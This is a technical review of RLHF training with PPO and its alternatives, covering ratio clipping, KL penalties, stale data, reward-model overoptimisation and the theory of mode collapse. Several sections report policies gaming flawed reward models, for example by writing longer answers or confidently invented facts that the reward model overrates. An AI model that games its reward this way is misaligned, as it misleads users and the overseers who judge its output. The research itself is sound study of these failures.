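In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) studied the components of PPO in language-model training. Most of their experiments trained a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness.

With ordinary PPO, the training loss stabilized and the reward model's scores kept rising, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the higher-scoring responses better. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model overrated, which Zheng and colleagues call pattern collapse. Its responses became uniformly longer, its KL divergence from the SFT model grew and its perplexity fell. Low perplexity on the policy's own responses means that it assigned very high probability to each next word. This collapse was both a training instability and a loss of variety,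 and it could not be detected from the loss or the reward.

The reward model had faults that a policy could exploit. On the Chinese test examples where it was least accurate, it gave higher scores to notably longer answers, some of which contained invented facts. In an English example, a user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. The reward model gave a higher score to an answer that confidently described kleicha as a kind of porridge than to one that asked for more details.

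Zheng and colleagues then tried the usual remedies and watched response length, perplexity and KL divergence as well as reward.

| Change to PPO | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Divide rewards by their running standard deviation | No clear effect |
| Normalise rewards and cut off extreme values | Stable for a while, with signs of a later collapse |
| Normalise advantages and cut off extreme values | Similar, but harder to tune |
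| Penalise KL divergence from the SFT model, with a coefficient of 0.05 | Lasting stability |
| Add a bonus for entropy | Lasting stability, but only with precise settings |
| Change the ratio clip's ε | Little effect |

Clipping extreme rewards limits what a policy can gain from any one response. Suppose the program subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation and clips the result at 0.3. A response two standard deviations above average then counts no more than one that is 0.3 standard deviations above it. This weakens the policy's incentive to produce whatever the reward model overrates but doesn't remove it, which may be why these runs seemed likely to collapse later.

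The KL penalty penalises the policy for moving away from the SFT model. A higher coefficient kept the policy closer and lowered the reward it reached. Some responses improved considerably while the divergence stayed close to zero. The entropy bonus could work about as well, but changing one threshold by 10 per cent was enough to make a run fail, so Zheng and colleagues advise against using the bonus.

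PPO-max, the paper's recommended recipe, combines the remedies that worked. It normalises rewards, cuts off extreme values and adds the KL penalty. It trains the value model before the policy starts to change, to make the first advantages less erratic. It also limits the size of each gradient and of changes in the value model's predictions, keeps only a small store of old responses, and mixes in ordinary pretraining text. Training remained stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts testing harmlessness, human judges preferred the PPO-max model's response 62 per cent of the time and the SFT model's 5 per cent. On helpfulness, the figures were 44 and 30 per cent.

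Zheng and colleagues discuss the ratio clip only in an appendix, among techniques they consider less important. They report that different clip values barely changed the results and that the clip did not stabilise training as the KL penalty did. The evidence comes from one model size, and changing the clip value ε is a milder test than removing the clip.

### Does a fine-tuned model need PPO's caution?

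Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) removed clipping in *Back to Basics*. They argue that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start from random weights, whose gradients are noisy and whose updates can be destructively large, whereas a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In a Llama model after SFT, they found that after the first generated token, about 60 per cent of the probability at each step went to a single token and more than 90 per cent to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Because so few tokens were likely, they expected gradients to vary much less than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

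They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. The clip was active less than 5 per cent of the time on average in every combination of model and dataset. When they switched off the clip and a similar limit on the value model in preliminary runs, the reward curve hardly changed. Removing the probability ratio as well, if anything, raised rewards slightly. But the published curves for these runs cover only about 80 steps and show only reward, which did not reveal pattern collapse in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

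Ahmadian and colleagues also compared PPO with simpler methods that have no clip. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats the whole response as a single action. It raises the response's log probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, such as the average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. If four frog stories score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best story has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of 1.33. Neither method trains a value model. "Vanilla policy gradient" in the table below is closer to PPO because it keeps a learned baseline for each token, but it drops the clip and the ratio. The figures are the percentages of test prompts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the one in the dataset.

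| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The simpler methods beat PPO in every comparison, but better tuning might have narrowed the gap. In the Llama dialogue runs, PPO's responses averaged only 16 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO, probably because something unrelated to the clip went wrong in training. The table is therefore good evidence that RLHF can work without a clip, but weaker evidence that the clip does harm.

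*Secrets of RLHF* and *Back to Basics* both report that the ratio clip made little difference, although the first describes PPO as fragile and the second describes its safeguards as superfluous. Zheng and colleagues found that the essential safeguard was the KL penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues kept a KL penalty in all their main experiments, with coefficients of 0.03 and 0.10, and write that optimising a reward model without it makes the text less coherent.

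### When the data are out of date

Ahmadian and colleagues took only two gradient steps on each batch, and clipping has no effect on the first. Their data therefore always came from a policy close to the one being trained, so clipping should have had little effect. InstructGPT's training took eight steps per batch, so its policy could move further from the one that generated the data.

A higher learning rate has the same effect, because each step moves the policy further. Asynchronous training does too. It saves time by having some computers generate responses while others update the model, but the policy may have gone through many updates by the time a response is used for training.

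In *QUATRO*, Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the data older while training Qwen math models with GSPO, a relative of PPO that clips one ratio for each whole response. In one set of runs they raised the number of updates per batch from one to two and then five, and in another they raised the learning rate in stages to ten times its starting value. Clipping was not enough to keep these runs stable. Performance became erratic and declined in both sets, and the share of responses outside the clipping range rose sharply. GSPO's clipping range is far narrower than PPO's, though, so the result may not apply to clipping individual tokens.

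Even a single update can use mismatched data, because large training systems often use one program to write responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Small numerical differences make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token, even when they run the same model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training in this setting needs a limit on updates when the learning rate is very low. The experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1,460 math problems that the model could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100 per cent accuracy on them.

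In the methods without a limit, the gap between the two programs' probabilities widened during training until performance collapsed. CISPO, one of these methods, collapsed sooner than a version without its cap on each token's weight. DPPO, which limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio, remained stable and came close to a perfect score.

Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse in a run with no limits on its updates. Blocking updates to tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough. The blocked updates made up no more than 0.5 per cent of the total. A looser threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse. Qi and colleagues suggest that training damages what the model has learned when it harshly penalises a token the model considers likely.

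Clipping can therefore matter even when it is rare, because blocking a handful of updates can keep a run from collapsing. PPO's ordinary clip would also have blocked all of these harmful updates, because a token whose probability falls by 0.5 or more has a ratio of at most 0.5, below the usual lower limit of 0.8. But this holds only if the ratio uses the probabilities from the program that generated the responses. Many training systems instead recompute the old probabilities with the training program. In the same experiment, a PPO variant that did this collapsed despite its clip, and so did DPPO when Qi and colleagues made the same change to it.

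| Experiment | Why the data were out of date | Restraint on the update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues, robots | Several passes over each batch | None | Worse than random on one task |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, RLHF | Two steps per batch | None in the clip-removal runs | No loss of reward |
| Lee and colleagues, math | Up to five updates per batch, or up to ten times the learning rate | Clip on whole responses | Unstable |
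| Qi and colleagues, math | Two programs with different probabilities | None | Collapse |
| Qi and colleagues, math | Two programs with different probabilities | Clip against recomputed probabilities | Collapse |

The age of the data explains much of the disagreement. Removing the clip does no harm when the policy has barely moved, but some limit becomes necessary when the mismatch is large. Other differences may matter too, because the language-model runs that collapsed were training on math problems with an automatic check, whereas the run that did well without a clip was ordinary RLHF. None of these experiments removed the clip from an RLHF run and then increased the number of steps per batch, which would show at what point RLHF begins to need it.

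### Judging a distribution by one token

If training on old data needs a limit, the ratio clip may still be the wrong one. The guarantee behind trust-region methods depends on how far the policy's whole distribution over next tokens has moved. One measure of this is total variation, the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Qi and colleagues derive a version of the guarantee for responses of at most T tokens:

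$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

Here J is the true expected reward, L is the improvement estimated from the old responses, ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D_max is the largest total variation at any point in any response. With 200 tokens, a largest reward of 1 and a D_max of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.08. If D_max rises to 0.01, the penalty is about 8, which is far more than any possible improvement, so the bound can no longer guarantee one. As with TRPO, the theory explains why small steps are safe but is too strict to use for choosing their size.

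PPO clips according to the ratio for the one token that the old policy sampled, not according to total variation. Total variation is half the average distance of the ratio from 1, so a single ratio is a very noisy estimate of it. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and an update moves "wise" from 0.90 to 0.75 and "old" from 0.10 to 0.25, a total variation of 0.15. Nine times out of ten, the sampled token was "wise", and its ratio of 0.83 is within the clipping range. Otherwise it was "old", and its ratio of 2.5 is far outside the range, even though the update is the same.

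The clip is strict towards rare tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained a small model with an ordinary clip, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. Removing both clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made training faster without destabilising it. So the clip blocks at least some updates that don't affect stability.

Larger experiments on about 13,000 math problems compared DPPO with GRPO, whose clip this time used the sampling program's probabilities. DPPO was stable in all five configurations. GRPO collapsed when training a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, so the clip does not always keep training stable, even when the ratio is measured against the right probabilities. Two RLHF experiments used a learned reward model. DPPO learned faster and reached a higher reward in both, but no collapse was reported under GRPO. These two results are better evidence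 that the clip is inefficient in RLHF than that it fails to keep training stable.

Lee and colleagues focus on the fact that clipping doesn't bring a response's probability ratio back once it has left the clipping range. Their method, QUATRO, sets a limit on policy change for each prompt and replaces the clip with a correction that grows as the ratio moves away from 1. It multiplies each response's gradient by the response's advantage minus the logarithm of its ratio. With an advantage of 0.5, the update raises the response's probability until the ratio reaches about 1.65. At a ratio of 2, the multiplier is −0.19, so the update lowers the probability.

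QUATRO remained stable with more updates per batch and at the higher learning rates that destabilised GSPO. When Lee and colleagues removed only the logarithm from QUATRO, the reward collapsed and the KL divergence jumped. They used a loose limit and two updates per batch to provoke instability. Under those conditions, the result supports their view that it matters to pull a response back as well as to stop pushing it away.

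### Stable training on the wrong reward

These limits do not change the policy's objective, so even a stable run can exploit faults in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this harms performance. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then used PPO to maximise a proxy's score and scored each policy's responses with the gold model.

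The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score continued to climb. A simple formula fits the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here π_init is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If, for illustration, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7.4 and falls back to its starting value at about 55. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the peak was higher and occurred at a larger divergence. More training data for the reward model generally helped. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy sooner.

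Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score. Each extra point of proxy score would then raise the gold score by half a point, and the gold score would never fall. The policy may instead be finding kinds of response that the reward model has rarely seen and misjudges badly. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in their collapsed model, whose responses had moved outside the range that the reward model could judge.

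At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect as ending the run sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also note that PPO's limit on each round's update makes the policy drift from its starting point much more slowly. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain. They did not run PPO without the limit, so the evidence is only suggestive, but the clip may reduce overoptimisation as well as any effect it has on preventing collapse.

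Zheng and colleagues called the KL penalty critical, which is compatible with the finding that it works like early stopping. The penalty cannot make a policy reliable once it is far from the SFT model, but it can keep the policy close enough that quality never starts to fall. A long run with the penalty can therefore look much better than one without it.

More recent work shows that the penalty can itself steady training if the programmer implements it correctly. An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimates. One is the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. The other, which is less noisy, is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, minus 1, minus the logarithm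 of that quotient. If the policy gives "blinked" a probability of 0.10 and the reference model gives it 0.05, the estimates are 0.69 and 0.19. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward or put it directly into the objective.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Put directly into the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Stable, with the best test scores | Often unstable |
| Less noisy estimate | Partial or complete collapse | Stable, with lower test scores |

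These results come from math training on fresh data with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Both estimates of the KL divergence are correct on average, but their gradients may not be. When the log ratio goes directly into the objective, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. InstructGPT's training used the version of the penalty that did best in these experiments, and GRPO usually uses the version that was stable but scored lower.

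Shah and colleagues then switched to asynchronous training with very old data, on an arithmetic game and on math problems. Runs without a KL penalty became unstable. The two versions of the penalty that had kept training stable on fresh data also did so here, with a coefficient of only 0.005. A program checked the answers, so there was no learned reward model to exploit, and the penalty's benefit therefore cannot come only from limiting such exploitation.

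Overoptimisation also occurs without PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for PPO also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. One shortcut these models learn is to write longer answers, but correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models trained with a tighter KL budget, relied on length more.

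## Theory: why maximising reward narrows responses under any algorithm

The policies that Gao and colleagues trained got worse because they exploited errors in the reward model. But even if the reward model is exactly right and training finds the best possible policy, that policy may still give almost the same response every time, whichever algorithm found it.

### The optimal policy

For a given prompt x, RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

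$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving this for r and substituting the result into J removes the reference model from the sum:

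$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so J is highest when the policy equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*.

Z cancels when we compare two responses, A and B:

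$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose A and B are the only two frog stories the model can write, the reference model gives them equal probabilities, and A scores 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, A becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as B, so the split is 88 to 12. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the split is more than 99 to 1.

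If the stories receive the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. For example, a 60 to 40 split in the reference model stays 60 to 40 at any β.

In the last case, the reference model again gives the two stories equal probabilities, but 60 per cent of raters prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B. A reward model that fits these raters exactly scores A higher by ln(60/40), or 0.405 points. With β at 0.1, the policy makes A 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as B, and B's share falls to about 1.7 per cent. With β at 0.02, B appears about once in 640 million responses. The policy reproduces the raters' 60 to 40 split only when β is 1.

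These results depend on the score gap divided by β, so the same β is a weaker penalty when a reward model's scores are widely spread than when they are tightly bunched. If a thousand frog stories tied for the top score, the optimal policy would still produce all of them, in the reference model's proportions. Exact ties are rare in RLHF because reward models give scores with many decimal places, but they are common in RLVR, where every correct answer usually scores 1.

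### Collapse as the correct solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude from this formula that the objective causes collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used" (*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, 2026). PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO have the same optimum if they use the same rewards, reference model and β, and DPO shares it.

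When the penalty is weak and rewards vary, the optimal policy is extremely narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty coefficient β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

With equal rewards, a rare correct answer never becomes more likely relative to a common one, even if the penalty is weakened. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. But if two correct answers start with a 60 to 40 split and keep it, no variety has been lost. The equal-reward result explains why reinforcement learning fails to restore variety missing from the reference model, while the unequal-reward result explains how it can destroy the variety already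 there.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, which response is more likely at the optimum depends on β. In one toy example, a familiar response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7 per cent, while a less familiar one has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26 per cent. The two are equally likely when β is 0.132. The familiar response is more likely at 0.15 and the less familiar one at 0.10. At 0.05, the less familiar response is about 22 times as likely as the familiar one. Both remain common only within a narrow range of β.

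*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula and concludes that KL regularisation "prevents mode collapse", because every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability. The theorem holds even if that probability is one in 640 million, in which case users would almost never see the response.

The optimum depends on the rewards as well as the objective, so the word "designed" in the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper goes a little too far. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs a reward that is positive for outputs the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The optimum is then exactly the mixture the designer wanted. Collapse results from combining the objective with the rewards and penalties developers normally use.

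### Why forward KL is not a cure

The usual penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. Dropping a response adds little to this penalty, because that response no longer enters the average. A forward KL divergence averages over the other distribution's responses instead. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL divergence from the demonstrations, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) notes that this divergence becomes infinite if the model gives a demonstrated response zero probability. Researchers have therefore tried a forward KL penalty in reinforcement learning, hoping to preserve variety.

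GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this hope rests on a misleading picture. Textbooks illustrate the two divergences by fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while forward KL stretches it over both. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so either divergence can lead it to the target. What matters is the target, and with a forward KL penalty it becomes

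$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses have the same reward, their ratio is again the reference model's ratio, so forward KL does nothing for a rare correct answer in RLVR.

It makes a large difference when rewards are unequal. The table applies both formulas to the raters who prefer A to B by 60 to 40.

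| β | B's share with reverse KL | B's share with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.00000016% | 2.4% |

Under forward KL, B's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. The share is still far below 40 per cent, the proportion of raters who prefer B, but a user who asked for a hundred stories would probably see B at least once.

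There is little experimental evidence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL penalties in math training with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reverse KL worked better, which the paper tentatively attributes to forward KL keeping entropy higher than is useful for math. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that replacing reverse KL with other divergences can reduce the loss of diversity in RLVR. Forward KL cannot change the ratio between two correct answers at the optimum, so any benefit for that ratio would have to arise earlier in training.

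### How a small majority takes over

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe the same effect as a distortion of voting. When raters choose between two responses, the optimal policy gives each a probability proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They say β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. The policy then produces a response preferred by 80 per cent of raters at least 99.9999 per cent of the time. Even if raters only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal policy uses that synonym nearly every time.

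In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case preference collapse. They trace the bias to KL regularisation and propose a different regulariser that makes the policy's probabilities match the raters' preferences.

Both papers blame the KL penalty, but removing it would make things worse. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. The penalty protects the minority's choice, though too weakly at the usual β. The better criticism is that one coefficient controls two separate effects:

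$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

H is the policy's entropy, so this term rewards variety. The other term rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Raising β to get more variety therefore also keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues give the entropy term its own coefficient, α, and leave β on the reference term. The optimal probability is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × exp(r/α). With β at 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increases story B's share from 1.7 to about 12 per cent, and raising α to 1 gives the full 40 per cent.

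The high α that produces this variety also flattens the differences in probability that come from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a fluent sentence 1,000 times the probability of a garbled one. With α ten times β, that factor shrinks to 1,000^0.1, or about 2, and keeping the text fluent depends almost entirely on the reward.

Slocum and colleagues tested the idea with Soft Preference Learning, a variant of DPO that uses neither PPO nor its clip. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model for 5,000 steps on comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. In two samples of a two-sentence story about a doctor, the model trained with ordinary DPO named her Dr. Amelia both times. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 changed the name in one story but turned the other into fragments of computer code. The model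 trained with Soft Preference Learning, with α set to twice β, wrote readable stories about Dr. Alanna and Dr. Emma Hughes.

Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures. Quality still fell as diversity increased, and the best settings lay between ordinary DPO and a full match with the raters.

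Variety also helped on hard math problems when the model could make many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, a model trained with Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

These results support the theory, because changing only the objective changed the variety of the responses. They also show why a developer might accept some narrowing. Raters disagreed on about 37 per cent of the comparisons in the chat data, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random error. Amplifying the majority preference corrects such errors, because a majority can be more reliable than any one rater. However, the formula also amplifies the majority when the other raters have unusual taste and are not mistaken.

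### Paying more for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead of the penalty. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), looks in each batch for responses whose reward reaches a chosen threshold. It takes as its anchor, z, the one that the reference model considers most likely. Every response y that reaches the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

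This raises the reward of rarer good responses just enough to make all good responses equally likely at the optimum. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent and β is 0.1, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.041, and each answer has an optimal probability of 50 per cent. *SAGE*, a related method for reasoning models, reshapes the reference distribution instead of the reward.

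In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave it a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary rewards, the model ended up giving a single answer in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. With MARA, the model learned in many runs to give both numbers about equally often and still got the format right.

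MARA worked here, but the ordinary runs collapsed further than the formula predicts. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy would have kept the starting ratio of their probabilities. Any run that settled on 2 reversed the model's initial preference. Something during training must have pushed these policies away from the optimum.

The other language test gave almost the opposite result. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, then sampled ten responses to each prompt in NoveltyBench. A different reward model scored their quality.

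| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | Embedding diversity | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct answers by less than the standard errors of about 0.25. Embedding diversity fell by about an eighth, and MARA did not prevent that. Only the forward KL version of MARA gave noticeably more distinct answers than the untrained model, though the gain was modest compared with the standard errors. The theory of the optimum therefore predicted too little collapse in the numbers task and, unless β was unusually high, too much in the chat task.

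### Collapse on the way to the optimum

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that could account for the numbers task. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, which a softmax turns into probabilities, and follow it under plain gradient ascent on the average reward. The ratio between two outcomes i and j changes over time as

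$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where p is an outcome's probability and A its advantage. The probabilities appear on the right because the policy samples common outcomes more often, so they contribute more to each update. An outcome that is already ahead therefore tends to pull further ahead.

Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30 per cent of the time, correct answer B 20 per cent and wrong answers the rest. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the average reward is 0.5, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.5. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B. If we treat all wrong answers as one outcome and solve the equations, A's share of the correct answers rises from 60 per cent to about 83 per cent when wrong answers have fallen to 1 per cent of the total, and to about 93 per cent when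 they have fallen to 0.1 per cent.

The drift slows as errors disappear, because the advantages of the correct answers approach zero. Sinha and colleagues describe exponential growth even when rewards are equal, but in this example the equation gives much slower growth. If every answer were correct from the start, all the advantages would be zero and the ratio would not change.

Any mixture of the correct answers A and B has an average reward of 1, so expected return does not favour either, although the paper's title names it as the cause of the imbalance. The imbalance comes from how gradient ascent updates the policy. TRPO follows a natural gradient, which in this simple setting changes each log probability in proportion to the advantage alone, so two equally good answers would keep the same ratio of probabilities. This kind of collapse therefore depends on the algorithm, unlike the one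 GX-Chen and colleagues derive.

Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds with KL regularisation. Their proof does not cover that case, and a KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model's ratio, though the pull may be too weak to notice. When A's share has risen from 60 to 83 per cent, a β of 0.001 gives B an advantage of only about 0.001 points of reward. With a penalty that small, random differences between samples could easily determine which number a model settles on.

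Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by how often the outcome occurs in the group of sampled responses. Suppose six of eight responses give answer A, two give answer B, and both answers are correct, with a reward of 1. Each A then gets a scaled reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25 = 4. In theory, the policy settles at a point where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

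Sinha and colleagues added this to GRPO, trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles with several valid solutions, and measured what share of those solutions the trained model could find.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The clip and KL penalty cannot explain the difference, because they were the same in both versions of GRPO. The size of the gain depends on tuning. On causal graphs, the 15 tested combinations of group size and scaling limit gave results between 17.6 and 43.9 per cent. The table shows the highest result, but even the lowest was slightly above that of ordinary GRPO.

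The method would not transfer easily to RLHF. It requires rewards that are never negative, but InstructGPT's scores could be negative. It also requires outcomes that repeat. Eight frog stories will almost always be eight different texts, each with a frequency of one in eight, so the scaling would multiply every reward by eight and leave their relative sizes unchanged. Someone would first have to decide which stories count as the same. Sinha and colleagues also say that the method does not apply directly to PPO with a learned value model.

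### Is PPO's advantage to blame?

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (Turner and Einhorn, 2023) proposes a cause closer to PPO itself. In its example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Both words start at 50 per cent. The value model initially predicts 0 and, after each attempt, predicts the reward just received.

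| Word tried | Predicted value | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| party | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| party | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| wedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The prediction keeps moving between 0.5 and 1, so "wedding" repeatedly receives positive advantages and its probability approaches 1. Turner and Einhorn object that the model can get unlimited reinforcement from one kind of event. They suggest comparing each reward with the earlier prediction for the same word. Once the model has learned both rewards, every advantage is zero, and the probabilities stop at about 62 and 38 per cent.

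The collapse would happen even without the swings. Suppose the value model is always exact. When "wedding" has a probability of 0.73, the true average reward is 0.865, so "wedding" has an advantage of 0.135 and "party" one of −0.365. Training still favours "wedding" until "party" has disappeared. A commenter on the post also argued that the swings come from the learning rate and do not cause mode collapse. Turner replied that they did cause it in his example, and that his method converges at the same learning rate.

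The split of 62 to 38 is the ratio exp(0.5), which the formula for the optimal policy gives when β is 1 and the reference probabilities are equal. In this simple setting, the new advantage adds each reward to the word's starting log probability, as a KL penalty with that coefficient would. The proposal therefore avoids collapse by changing which policy training converges to, so its success here fits the explanation based on the objective.

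Einhorn tested both versions on a tiny transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Alternating between cooperation and defection earned the most reward. PPO learned to alternate almost at once. With the new advantage, the model alternated at first and then drifted slowly towards mixed play, though results were inconsistent across ten trials. Turner and Einhorn leaned towards thinking it was heading for uniformly random choices, which their theory does not predict. A planned comparison on pretrained language models failed because the models never learned the text game. Turner wrote in a footnote that later evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse than he had believed.

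Another commenter pointed out that some collapse is desirable. A policy choosing between ice cream and a slap in the face should not sometimes choose the slap just for variety.

### Real training stops early

Real training rarely reaches the optimal policy that the formula describes. Even with only two responses, progress slows near the end. In the equation from Sinha and colleagues, the log ratio then changes at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better response. That rate is about 15 times lower when p is 0.983 than when p is 0.5.

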